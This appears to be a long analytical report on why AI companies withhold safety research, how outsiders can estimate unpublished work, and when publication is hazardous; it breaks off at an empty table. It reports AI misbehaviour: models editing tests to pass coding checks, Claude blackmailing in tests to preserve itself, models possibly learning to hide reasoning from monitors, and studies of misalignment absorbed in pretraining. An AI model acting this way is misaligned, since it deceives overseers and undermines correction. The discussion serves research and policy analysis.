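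A sudden drop in a company's publications might mean that it has changed its publication policy. Strauss and colleagues found that the number of generative AI papers fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, and suggested that the company might be holding papers back for competitive reasons. But the number also fell at Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon University, UC Berkeley and the University of Washington. Three universities are unlikely to have started withholding research in the same year, so part of the drop may be an artifact of the database used to count papers. The figures cover all generative AI research, so they do not show whether safety papers fell at the same rate.

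#### Methods that system cards mention

System cards mention some of the methods a company uses. An outsider can list every test, safeguard and training technique in a card, then look for a paper, post or code that explains each one well enough for someone else to try it. If a card mentions 25 methods and 10 have no such explanation, 40% of the card's methods are undescribed.

System cards cover only work that contributed to a released model and that the company chose to mention, so failed techniques rarely appear. Some changes to released models are also missing. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final safety tests and did not mention them in the model card. Other disclosures are too vague for an outsider to extract a list of methods. When the institute asked which safeguards Anthropic requires for models that its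 own staff use, the company described a "nuanced rigorous approach" that depends on the circumstances.

#### The delay before publication

Some research that seems to be missing has only been delayed. Google DeepMind's reported embargo alone would delay certain papers by six months. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its models had engaged in blackmail, and published an explanation and remedy in 2026. Comparing a company's projects and papers from the same year will therefore overestimate how much research it keeps private.

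If researchers knew how long after a project ends its papers usually come out, they could correct for the delay. Suppose 30% of the papers a lab eventually publishes come out within six months of the project's end. By September, the lab has published three papers on projects that ended in March. Dividing 3 by 0.3 gives an estimated total of ten, so seven are probably still to be published. Insurers make a similar correction for accidents that customers have not yet reported.

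Outsiders rarely know when a project ended. In May 2026, for example, OpenAI reported that it had accidentally graded some models on their written reasoning during training. Researchers worry that this could teach a model to hide what it is doing, although OpenAI found no clear evidence of that. OpenAI had already released the affected models, but their release dates do not show when it discovered the mistake.

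Estimates of the typical delay also tend to be too short, because they can't include the slowest papers, which have not appeared yet. In the example, the true share of papers published within six months might be 20% instead of 30%, in which case the lab would eventually publish 15 papers. Even an accurate correction leaves out projects that the company will never publish.

#### Asking the staff

A survey could ask a random sample of safety staff about the last project they finished and whether the company published it. If everyone used the same definitions of safety research and publication, the answers would be better evidence than the accounts of a few people who chose to speak. Large projects would need less weight in the results, since a project with twenty people is twenty times as likely to be reported as a one-person project.

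People surveyed might refuse to take part, or might give safe answers, especially at a company that has dismissed staff over confidential information. A technique called randomised response gives them some protection. Each person flips a coin in private. Those who get heads answer "yes" regardless of the truth, and those who get tails answer honestly whether the company has ever stopped them from publishing a safety finding. Nobody can then tell from a "yes" alone whether the company stopped that person from publishing.

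The overall result is still informative. If 70% of the staff answer "yes", the coin accounts for 50 percentage points and the other 20 come from the half who answered honestly, so about 40% of the staff have had a finding blocked. This is a share of people, not projects. Ten people who worked on the same blocked paper would all answer "yes", and a finding that nobody tried to publish would not count.

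### Comparing two incomplete lists

Ecologists can estimate how many fish live in a pond without catching them all. For example, they might catch 40 fish, mark them and put them back, then later catch 30 fish and find that 12 are marked. Since 12 out of 30 is 40%, the 40 marked fish are probably about 40% of the population, so the pond has about 100 fish.

The same calculation works for research projects, given two separate lists of them. One researcher might compile a list from interviews with former employees, and another from system cards, job advertisements and conference talks. Suppose the first list has 40 of a lab's safety projects, the second has 30, and 12 appear on both.

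estimated total = (first list × second list) / projects on both = (40 × 30) / 12 = 100

The two lists together contain 58 different projects (40 + 30 − 12), so about 42 of the estimated 100 are on neither list. If the lab has published 45 projects, the published share is about 45%. Unlike the other methods, this one estimates how many projects no outsider has heard of.

The calculation assumes that being on one list makes a project no more or less likely to be on the other. That is doubtful for company research, because former employees remember the big projects, which are also the ones the company mentions in system cards and talks. In the next example, the lab really has 140 safety projects, 40 prominent and 100 obscure.

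| | Prominent projects | Obscure projects | All projects together |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 40 | 100 | 140 |
| On the first list | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| On the second list | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| On both lists | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Estimated total | 40 | 100 | 100 |

Each list contains half of the prominent projects, but the first contains a fifth of the obscure ones and the second a tenth. The lists still have 40 and 30 projects and share 12, so the formula again gives 100. But the true total is 140, so the lab has published 32% of its projects, not 45%. There are 82 projects on neither list, almost twice the estimated 42.

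Both lists contain many prominent projects, so they overlap more than two unbiased lists of the same length would. The larger overlap suggests that they cover nearly all the projects. The estimated total is therefore too low and the published share too high, which makes the company look more open than it is.

Estimating prominent and obscure projects separately solves the problem in this example. The formula gives 20 × 20 / 10 = 40 prominent projects and 20 × 10 / 2 = 100 obscure ones, which add up to the correct 140. With real data, though, an outsider may not know which projects were prominent inside the company, and an estimate that depends on an overlap of two projects is very sensitive to chance.

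Other problems make the estimated total too high instead, by reducing the number of matches between the lists. If one list comes mostly from interpretability researchers and the other from people who work on safeguards, few projects will appear on both. A match will also be missed if nobody realises that an internal code name on one list and a public name on the other refer to the same project. In the first example, missing three of the 12 matches would raise the estimated total from 100 to 133 and lower the published share to 34%.

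Chance also matters when the numbers are this small. If there had happened to be 15 shared projects instead of 12, the estimate would be 80 projects and a published share of 56%. The estimate is therefore best reported as a wide range, with a warning about prominent projects.

The method would also improve counts of published work, which can omit public papers, as the first version of the study by Delaney and colleagues did. Comparing the study's corrected list with the Future of Life Institute's, for the period and definition they share, would give an estimate of how many published papers are on neither. Both lists are public, so anyone could try this without access to a company.

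### What outsiders cannot recover

Some projects leave no trace outside the company because no document mentions them and the few people who know about them do not talk. They cannot appear on either list, so even a perfect calculation would leave them out. If companies guard their most sensitive findings most closely, these projects may be among the most important.

Even with an accurate total, outsiders would not know what the unpublished projects found or why they were unpublished. Two labs could each publish 45 of 100 projects, with one withholding routine tests and the other withholding evidence that its safeguards fail. Outsiders also could not tell whether a manager had blocked a paper or nobody had had time to write it.

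A published paper also counts as complete even if reviewers made the authors cut part of it. Only the company and the authors have the earlier drafts that would show what was removed.

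## When does it pay a company to keep safety research to itself?

Safety hoarding means withholding useful safety research for commercial gain. *On closed-door AI safety research* proposed the term in 2025 and suggested that hoarding would mainly tempt a company's leaders and its strategy, legal and communications staff, and would tempt its safety researchers much less. A company might therefore hoard a finding that its own researchers would like to publish.

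### What a company can lose by publishing

Some safety research also makes a product better. Companies often train a model to write code by rewarding it when the code passes automated tests. Models sometimes learn to cheat, for example by editing the tests instead of repairing the program. This is a kind of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted. Safety researchers worry that more capable models could cheat in more dangerous ways, and customers want software that works. A company that finds a reliable fix can sell a better coding model than its rivals until they find a fix too, and publishing would help them find it sooner.

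A reputation as the only safe supplier is also valuable, especially with corporate customers, but a company loses it once its competitors become equally safe. Publishing safety research helps build that reputation. A company may therefore profit most by publishing enough to look like the leader without letting competitors catch up.

According to the essay, a company might also save an important result until the public cares more about AI safety, when the result would attract more attention. Waiting is risky because a competitor could publish the same result first, and because companies build reputations over many years.

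Future regulation is another reason to delay publishing. Suppose a government is likely to require proof that coding models report their failures honestly. A company that already has a working method could comply on the first day, while its rivals might need months to develop one and could lose customers meanwhile. If the company published the method now, it would give up this head start.

A company may benefit from keeping research private when a safety method works but is too expensive to use. For instance, it might discover that having a second model check everything the first one does prevents most serious failures but raises running costs by 40%. If it published this result without adopting the method, critics would ask why. Keeping the result private avoids that question. It doesn't protect a lead over rivals, since the company isn't using the method.

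Safety research can also help rivals build more capable models, as RLHF did. A company might withhold such work because it thinks faster progress would be dangerous, or because it wants the improvement for itself. Outsiders can't tell which from the decision alone, and the company may have both motives.

### The time it takes to write up

Researchers often need weeks to turn an internal result into a paper. They have to run extra experiments, explain the methods to people who don't know the company's systems, and get the draft through publication review. A company that cares about its scientific reputation may also set a high standard for what it publishes. Meanwhile, the next model needs testing, and applying a finding to that model usually takes priority over publishing it.

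The effort of writing up research matters most for small improvements. A team might make twenty minor changes to its safety tests in a year that together make the tests much better, though none is new enough for a paper. Delaney and colleagues listed the effort of writing a paper among the "mundane reasons" why companies' safety research might stay unpublished. An outsider who sees only that the company hasn't published could easily mistake this for hoarding.

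### What a company can gain by publishing

Delaney and colleagues expected a good reputation for safety to help a company attract customers and talented staff. Publications help it earn that reputation, since job candidates can read the work and see who did it. Scientists also build their careers on published work, so a company that prevents them from publishing may have to pay them more or lose some of them.

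Outside researchers may check published work for free. By repeating an experiment on a different model, they can learn whether the result holds more widely, or find an error that the company would otherwise have built into its next product.

Publishing can also give a company influence over how others judge it. *My Precious Crash Data* (Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), a study of driverless-car companies, pointed out that even companies unwilling to share data have a selfish interest in shaping safety standards. In AI, for example, if a company publishes its test for whether models cheat and the rest of the industry adopts it, customers will compare models on a test that the company's own model already passes.

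#### Did stricter publication rules cost Google DeepMind its staff?

If publishing helps with recruitment, a company that restricts it should find it harder to hire and keep researchers. Google DeepMind reportedly tightened its publication rules, and its hiring and retention then weakened, according to figures from Zeki Data, a British company that tracks technical staff. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reported that DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two by the third quarter of 2026. In 2022–23 its share of such hires across Europe, Africa and the Middle East was 49%, but by 2025–26 that share had dropped to 18.6%.

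Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, said the decline coincided with the stricter rules, and Zeki's researchers thought the rules might have made DeepMind less attractive to people who care about research. But over the same three years, DeepMind's work also shifted towards Gemini, and competitors began to offer enormous pay. Five current and former employees told Nolan that people had left because of rivals' cash offers, the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they went public, frustration with Google's position in AI, and low morale. A former engineer complained that people who had joined a research lab "were asked to build products for Google". Publication rules may be part of that complaint, but someone could object to building products even if DeepMind published everything.

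The leavers' destinations aren't clear evidence that they left over publication rules either. In the year before the analysis, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Meta had added its own review of research papers, and former OpenAI staff had described growing obstacles at OpenAI. Anthropic appears to be more open about safety research, but it generally doesn't publish capabilities research, so a researcher who wanted to publish better ways of training models would gain little by moving there.

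The ratio of hires to departures can also be misleading. Suppose a company hires 120 people and loses 10, a ratio of 12 to 1. If it later hires 40 and loses 20, the ratio is 2 to 1. Departures have only doubled, and the drop in hiring accounts for the rest of the change. Fast-growing companies have high ratios because they hire so many people. Anthropic's was 22 to 1 in 2025, and its research and engineering staff had been growing by about 152% a year, compared with 27% at DeepMind.

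Zeki used public information on 20,900 people at ten companies, which may miss some staff, and its published figures combine safety researchers with other employees. A better test would compare departures among DeepMind researchers whose papers fell under the embargo with departures among colleagues whose papers did not, before and after it took effect. If departures rose mainly in the first group, the embargo would be a likely cause. For now, the stronger evidence that restrictions lead people to leave comes from individuals such as Carlini, who complained about the restrictions when he left.

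### A simple decision rule

These costs and benefits can go into a single comparison. A company that cares only about its own interests publishes a finding when

B + sH > C + L

- **B** is what the company gains in reputation and recruits.
- **H** is the harm avoided when others use the method.
- **s** is the share of that harm the company would have suffered itself.
- **C** is the cost of writing up.
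- **L** is the competitive advantage it loses.

Suppose a company has found a fix for cheating on coding tests. In millions of dollars, B = 10, H = 1,000, C = 1 and L = 100, and s is 5%.

Gain from publishing: 10 + (5% × 1,000) = 60

Cost of publishing: 1 + 100 = 101

The company withholds the fix because publishing would leave it $41 million worse off. Society would still gain from publication, because others would avoid $950 million of harm that the company doesn't count. Rivals and their customers would receive much of the $100 million advantage the company would give up, so that part is not a loss to society. Even if all of it were counted as a loss, publishing would have a total benefit of $1,010 million and a total cost of $101 million.

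The next table changes one number at a time.

| Change | Gain | Cost | Decision | Where the decision switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 101 | Withhold | |
| L falls from 100 to 40 | 60 | 41 | Publish | L below 59 |
| s rises from 5% to 10% | 110 | 101 | Publish | s above 9.1% |
| B rises from 10 to 60 | 110 | 101 | Publish | B above 51 |
| H rises from 1,000 to 2,000 | 110 | 101 | Publish | H above 1,820 |
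| C falls from 1 to 0 | 60 | 100 | Withhold | Never |

The lost advantage, L, falls as rivals get closer to finding the fix themselves. A company might therefore withhold the fix today and publish it next year. This is the commercial reason for an embargo, but others go without the fix in the meantime. If the delay reduces H from 1,000 to 800 and L from 100 to 40, publishing late gains the company 50 at a cost of 41, so it publishes, but only after $200 million of avoidable harm has occurred.

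The company's share of the harm, s, rises if people blame the whole industry for one company's accident. A disaster involving a rival's model could lead to strict new laws or frighten customers away from AI, which would hurt the company too. But a company's owners cannot lose more than the company is worth. If a catastrophe would cost the world $10 trillion and the company is worth $300 billion, its financial share of the harm is at most 3%.

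Making papers cheaper to write wouldn't change whether the company publishes the coding fix, but it can change whether it publishes a minor finding. Take one with no competitive value, for which B = 0.05, H = 2, s = 5% and C = 0.2. The company would gain $150,000 from publishing and spend $200,000, so it leaves the finding unpublished even though it has no reason to keep it secret and publishing would spare others $1.9 million of harm. If the researchers could post a rough note for $50,000, the company would publish.

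Nobody outside a company knows these numbers, and its own staff could only guess at most of them. The rule also assumes that publishing does no harm, and it omits what employees and founders care about besides money. Bad publicity can count as a negative B, which would make publication less likely. The rule applies only after the research is finished. If the company had expected to give the fix away, it might not have paid for the work, so a policy that removes the advantage of secrecy could also reduce the amount of research.

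### Evidence from driverless cars

The clearest evidence that companies treat safety knowledge as a competitive advantage comes from the car industry. In 2023, Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed twelve people who worked with driving data, each at a different organisation. Six worked at traditional carmakers or their suppliers, and six at organisations specialising in driverless technology, including a university. The researchers asked the interviewees how they used records of crashes and near-crashes, and why companies so rarely shared them.

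All twelve interviewees saw benefits in sharing. One remarked that many driverless cars were covering the same streets around San Francisco to collect the same data. The interviewees also thought companies could solve the usual practical problems. For example, most companies already protected people's privacy by blurring faces, and some interviewees regarded privacy as an excuse for not sharing.

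They worried mainly that the records would reveal how a company designs its cars. A rival could learn which situations the company considers dangerous, how it organises its machine learning and where its cars fail. One team had noticed that a person lying on the ground was a useful sign that a car had hit a cyclist or motorcyclist, and anyone who saw the team's labelled data could copy the idea. Finding and labelling such events was also expensive, and one company employed 600 to 700 people to label data. "The data is the new gold," another interviewee said, because the company that first develops a solution is first to market.

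Sandhaus said in *Why companies don't share AV crash data* (Kelley, 2025) that autonomous-vehicle companies compete mainly over who has the crash data, because a company can use it to train its AI not to repeat an error. Sandhaus had expected the companies to have much more knowledge in common.

The study shows how twelve people explained their companies' behaviour. It did not measure how much data the companies withheld or how many crashes sharing might have prevented. The researchers recruited participants through personal contacts, which may have favoured people unusually willing to talk, and the interviews reflect a Western point of view.

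The comparison between driverless-car companies and frontier labs works well for research that improves a product. If a lab published the 5,000 examples that taught a coding model to report its failures, rivals would learn what the lab considers a failure and how it makes training data, much as they would from a car company's labelled crash records. The comparison is weaker for research on catastrophic risk. Safety is central to what a driverless-car company sells, and regulators can keep its cars off the road until it shows they are safe. AI companies can usually release a model without meeting such a requirement, so they have less to gain from a lead in safety.

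The share of harm, s, probably differs too. When a rival's car crashes, the victims and the rival suffer most, and other companies might win customers. A catastrophe caused by a rival's AI could hurt everyone, including the lab that had kept the remedy private. Car companies mostly lack this reason to share safety research.

Companies may still publish flattering results. American regulators have required reports of incidents involving automated driving since 2021, but they do not require companies to report miles driven, which are needed to calculate a crash rate. According to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026), Waymo volunteers its mileage and other companies do not. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an independent research group, used that mileage to calculate that Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities. The mileage helps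 show how safe the cars are without revealing how Waymo made them safe, so L is small and B is large. A company with a poor record would have good reason to withhold its mileage, though withholding it doesn't prove that a company's cars are worse.

A company can also share a problem and keep its solution. Sandhaus suggested turning dangerous situations into "exam questions" that every driverless car must pass, and a co-author, Qian Yang, thought companies would gladly contribute questions their own cars could already handle. A frontier lab could publish its tests for cheating but not the fix. If the tests alone avoided $200 million of harm and cost the lab $5 million of its advantage, with B, s and C as before, the lab would gain $20 million at a total cost of $6 million. It would therefore publish the tests, though others would still have to find their own fix.

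### Do customers pay for lower catastrophic risk?

A commenter on *On closed-door AI safety research* objected that customers have little reason to pay for protection against catastrophe. A disaster would affect them whichever company they bought from, and one customer's choice hardly changes its likelihood. Businesses likewise neglect greenhouse gas emissions because everyone shares the damage. Even a perfectly altruistic customer would have no reason to reward a company for keeping a safety method to itself, because sharing it would reduce the risk further.

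If the reader is right, a company gains almost nothing by keeping this kind of research secret. With L = 5 instead of 100 in the main example, it would gain 60 from publishing and lose 6. We would then expect companies to publish most of their work on catastrophic risk and withhold safety research that improves their products. Gao's description of OpenAI fits this prediction, since most of the unpublished work concerned practical risks. However, practical work is also less likely to be new enough for a paper, so the same pattern could appear even if the company wasn't trying to keep anything secret.

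The essayist replied that the two kinds of risk are hard to separate. A model that secretly diverts computing power to its own tasks may be a warning of something catastrophic, but it also wastes a customer's money. The reader agreed about that example. Another commenter pointed to scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems on work that people cannot easily check. This commenter thought it made up a large part of the labs' safety research and also helped the labs build more capable models.

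The overlap is growing as companies sell agents that can act on a customer's computer systems. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst described misbehaving models as an operational risk that could bring legal liability, higher security costs and lost trust among business customers. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company's filing for its sale of shares mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated alignment mostly as an ordinary product problem. If customers and investors see alignment as part of reliability, a method that reduces catastrophic risk may also be worth money, which would raise L again.

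The objection is therefore strongest for research with no use in a product, such as a study of whether some future model could hide its goals. A company gives up little by publishing such research, so competition is unlikely to be the reason if it refuses. Adler described pushback at OpenAI on work that drew attention to extinction-level risk, and fear of bad publicity would explain that pushback better than safety hoarding would.

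## When is it dangerous to publish safety research?

An information hazard is a risk that arises from the spread of true information. Publishing safety research can create one in three ways. Attackers can use a description of a safeguard to get around it, companies can use an alignment technique to build more powerful models, and future models can pick up bad behaviour from papers about it. A company may cite one of these dangers when its real motive is commercial, so the quality of the evidence for each danger matters.

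### Helping attackers

Companies employ people to attack their own models and find weaknesses before criminals do. Publishing a full account of a successful attack helps other developers fix the same weakness, but it also lets readers repeat the attack. *On closed-door AI safety research* generally argues for more openness but accepts that companies should withhold these details when the attack works on a capable model already in public use.

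Computer security deals with this problem through coordinated disclosure, which Google DeepMind calls responsible disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program agrees on a publication date with the program's maker, which gives the maker a reason to fix the flaw quickly. Once users have the fix, called a patch, the researcher publishes the details so that other programmers can look for the same flaw in their own software.

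*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) explains why openness usually works for software. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves, so publishing it gives them little. Flaws in other fields can be harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. The only complete protection was to stop using master keys, which meant changing locks by hand all over the world, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible.

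How much a publication helps attackers depends on their skill. Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse a model. Twenty could find a way past its safeguards unaided, another 180 could do it by following a detailed paper, and the other 800 would need a ready-made tool. Publishing the paper raises the number of capable attackers from 20 to 200, and publishing the tool raises it to 1,000. Shevlane and Dafoe used the term "Goldilocks zone" for people like the 180, who are skilled enough to apply research but not to produce it. A general description of the weakness might help few of them but still be enough for defenders to know where to look.

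Shevlane and Dafoe were responding to the argument over GPT-2, in which several researchers borrowed the case for openness from computer security. A University of Washington team had released Grover, its model for writing fake news, arguing that attackers could easily build their own and defenders needed something to study. Two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 and published their version to show that withholding it was futile. Shevlane and Dafoe answered that less capable attackers matter too. They also thought AI misuse would be harder to fix than software vulnerabilities, because it often exploits social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice, that no update can change. Criminals had already used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone.

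Research on defence can also help attackers. The Grover team found that when they removed every AI-written news article their detector caught, the remaining articles were harder to detect, unless the detector had trained on many like them. An attacker with a copy of the detector could filter articles in the same way.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. They reasoned from examples and did not measure misuse. They also left out other benefits of openness, such as letting outsiders hold labs to account. They considered AI research in general, whereas safety research is usually more useful to defenders.

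A frontier lab that runs its model on its own computers can change a filter for every user on the same day. But a filter that blocks one attack may miss a slightly different one, because the underlying weakness lies in what the model has learned. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, nobody can recall them. If the same attack works on several companies' models, whoever finds it also has to warn all of them before publishing.

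### Speeding up capabilities

RLHF is the usual example of safety research that also advanced capabilities. Paul Christiano began working on it at OpenAI in 2017, later led the team, and left in early 2021. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023), he argued that researchers needed to put simple alignment techniques into practice before they could study how those techniques fail. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, use the same components.

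Christiano thought that RLHF had only a small effect on capabilities. He argued that companies could have achieved nearly as much by training models to imitate good answers, and that someone else would have developed RLHF before long. He guessed that his work at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

One critic in the comments thought the harm was much greater, estimating that ChatGPT had the same effect as $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, mostly because RLHF had made it so successful. Christiano replied that ChatGPT was popular because it was free, easy to use and built on a model that had improved while few people were watching. The two disagreed less once the critic explained that the $10 billion was part of a total of $200 billion to $500 billion. Christiano then estimated that an increase of that size might bring artificial general intelligence forward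 by one to two weeks, and that not releasing ChatGPT at all would have delayed it by one to four weeks. The critic believed that money drawn in by ChatGPT had three to five times the effect of other AI investment, which would raise the estimate of one to two weeks to between three and ten.

The commenters looked for evidence in two pairs of models. OpenAI had trained one version of GPT-3.5 to imitate highly rated answers and the next with RLHF. Christiano saw only a modest difference between them, but OpenAI might also have changed the training data. The critic's example was Sydney, the erratic chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in early 2023. The critic guessed that Microsoft had trained Sydney without RLHF and believed that the result was commercially unusable.

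Another commenter argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work made no difference to safety, and if they wouldn't have, it sped up capabilities. Christiano answered that most research matters because it makes things happen sooner. That is reasonable, but it applies to the harm as well as the benefit. The benefit of earlier safety research still has to be weighed against the harm of earlier capabilities, and nobody in the discussion had a way to measure that benefit.

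Christiano also warned that holding back methods like RLHF could lead people to underestimate AI for longer, then advance it more abruptly when they noticed what it could do. One reader replied that people could also decide not to rush at that point.

A publication reviewer decides only whether to release research that already exists, which is a narrower decision than the one Christiano was defending. The estimate of one to four weeks was for releasing ChatGPT, whereas OpenAI had been publishing papers on RLHF since 2017. The critic argued that others would not have developed RLHF soon, claiming that no capabilities-focused lab except Anthropic, which had many of the same staff, had set up its own RLHF training before ChatGPT appeared. If that claim is right, it also suggests that a successful product spread the technique more effectively than five years of papers.

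The risk varies with the kind of research. A new training method is likely to help a rival build a better product, while a test that reveals deception exposes a problem the rival has to fix. Interpretability research falls between the two, because understanding a network might help engineers make it more efficient.

### Teaching models to misbehave

A language model first learns by predicting huge amounts of text, much of it from the internet, in a stage called pretraining. The text includes science fiction about murderous machines and safety papers about models that lie and cheat. A model later used as an AI assistant may behave like the AIs in that text. Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, named this effect "self-fulfilling misalignment" in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*, published under the pen name TurnTrout (2025). He has also described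 it as still "pretty hypothetical", according to Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea by training models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varying only the text about AI. Each model trained on about 550 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. For one model, they filtered out most discussion of AI, about 9% of the pretraining data. For two others, they kept the ordinary text and added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, about AIs in high-stakes situations. The AIs chose the harmful action in one model's documents and the safe action in the other's.

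They then gave each model 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor could make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios, but not those in the other 1,503. The table gives the share of misaligned choices.

| Training text | Scenarios with matching documents | Scenarios without |
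|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Removing discussion of AI helped, so ordinary text about AI seems to make these models worse. But the filter removed fiction, news and much else along with safety papers, so the result doesn't show how much the papers contributed. The added stories of bad behaviour are closer to a paper on misalignment, and they raised the rate of misaligned actions by only six percentage points on matching scenarios and had no effect on the others. After every model had received the same further training on conversations, the one with the added bad examples chose the misaligned action less often than the one trained on ordinary text.

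The quantity of text also matters. The added documents came to about 5.5 billion tokens, or 275,000 papers if a typical paper has 20,000 tokens, and frontier models train on far more text than these small models did. It is still unclear whether the share of such text or the absolute amount matters more. Turner wrote in his post that self-censorship would probably have too small an effect to matter among trillions of other tokens, and that pessimists about AI should not stop sharing their opinions.

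In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported an attempt to reproduce the effect in a larger model, about the size of its o4-mini. The researchers added 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' good or bad documents during midtraining, a stage between pretraining and the training that teaches a model to reason and answer questions. The models differed in the expected direction on the original scenarios, though by less. The good and bad documents mostly gave similar results on a range of chat tests. On tests where the model acted as an agent, neither model differed reliably from one that had skipped midtraining. The model trained on bad documents behaved better than the one trained on good documents on one benchmark. OpenAI had left out its usual safety training to isolate the effect, so its released models could respond differently.

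Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, studied how easily later training overrides such text. They trained a model of about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens about a fictional charter for assigning crews to trading ships. They then gave it 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. In a second version, they changed 164 of the examples (2%) to favour profit, and the model followed the charter 13% of the time. Both versions endorsed the charter about equally in conversation, so a chat test would not have revealed the change.

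Later training could therefore undo the influence of bad text as well as good. However, Baines and colleagues warned that their methods might not match current practice at frontier labs, and said more openness from the companies would help settle the question. Outsiders can't easily judge whether papers contaminate frontier models when the companies keep their training methods private.

Critics told AI Futures, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, to stop describing AI takeovers in case doing so caused one. AI Futures' reply, *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, accepts that the effect is possible but cites an experiment on reward hacking in which even simple further training removed most of the tendency. According to AI Futures, the effect usually requires the harmful text to be very prominent and the model to get little training against it afterwards.

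Claude's blackmail in tests is a possible example of what happens when the later training has a gap. Anthropic concluded that the model had probably fallen back on tendencies from pretraining. The Next Web (2026) quoted Anthropic's researchers as believing that the source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation." They prefer this explanation but have not proved it, and Silicon Canals corrected an article in October 2026 that had presented the explanation as established fact. Silicon Canals also noted that later Claude models' pretraining data may have included descriptions of the blackmail test. If so, publishing the test made it less reliable, because those models might recognise it.

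#### Filtering and marker strings

AI companies can leave selected documents out of a model's training data while people continue to read them. Authors can make this easier by adding a canary string, a long unique code that marks the document for exclusion. BIG-bench, a collection of language tests, introduced the idea in 2022 to keep models from memorising the answers. Safety researchers have since added canary strings to some of their data on misaligned behaviour.

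Canary strings work only if companies choose to look for them and people who copy the text keep them in. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* pointed out that Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 can both reproduce the BIG-bench string. Text containing the string must therefore have reached their training data, but that text may not have included the test questions, because blog posts about the tests contain the string too. Google instead removes text that includes known test questions, which also catches copies without a string. But this method would miss a paper explaining how a company monitors its models, because such a paper has no test questions to match.

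Filtering every discussion of misalignment out of training data may not be the best defence. In experiments by Tice and colleagues, adding examples of good AI behaviour reduced misaligned choices much more than filtering did, and combining the two worked about as well as adding the examples alone. Many of the examples showed an AI considering the harmful option and rejecting it, which was rare in the filtered data. The researchers thought filtering might still be useful for removing specific details, such as how to tell when someone is monitoring a model's reasoning.

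A company might also want its safety staff to have a model that knows those details. In 2026, Anthropic developed a method that approximates several models trained on differently filtered data, using about as much compute as training one. In its example, a vetted laboratory could use the model's knowledge of advanced virology, but the public could not. A company could perhaps treat research on monitoring the same way. Because remedies like these exist, the risk of contaminating training data is a weak reason to keep a whole paper private, although it can be a good reason to add a marker string.

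### Announcing a weakness but not the method

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had already told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They said the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics and had always existed, but they did not name the affected algorithms or publish their methods. They also restricted access to the findings and strengthened the safeguards that stop their models from helping anyone develop similar attacks.

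Defenders can do a lot with so little information because a replacement already exists. The US standards agency NIST has published newer encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers. These use different mathematics, and the companies said the weaknesses do not affect the new standards. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems to them in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. Other organisations can also switch without knowing how the attack works.

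Attackers also learned that the weaknesses existed, which encourages people to search for them. But two companies had found such weaknesses separately, which suggests that a capable adversary could too. The companies cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had written that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

Partial disclosure caused some confusion. On 2 December, three federal bodies said there was no immediate and widespread threat, but one of them, the National Security Agency, called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information in a separate notice. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). The companies did not say whether the weaknesses affected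 the mathematics behind bitcoin, so bitcoin owners could not tell whether they were at risk. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay reported in *The world is not ending* (2026) that a week of conflicting warnings had rattled markets. Outside cryptographers also could not check the finding.

This was a security finding, not alignment research, so it is only a partial model. Announcing the problem first and withholding the method works when people can protect themselves without knowing the method. It would also work if a company discovered that a common safeguard was unreliable and other companies could switch to a better one. But alignment has no equivalent of the NIST standards. If a lab announced that its models had learned to hide their reasoning and withheld the details, other labs would know about the problem but might not know what to test or how to fix it.

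### Four questions for a reviewer

Before deciding whether to publish a paper, a reviewer could ask who could misuse it, who could use it for defense, how soon others would find the same thing, and whether a partial release would keep most of the benefit. The next table applies these questions to three hypothetical findings, including the training fix for a coding model that falsely reports success.

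| Finding | Who could misuse it? | Who could defend with it? | How soon would others find it? | Would a partial release be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
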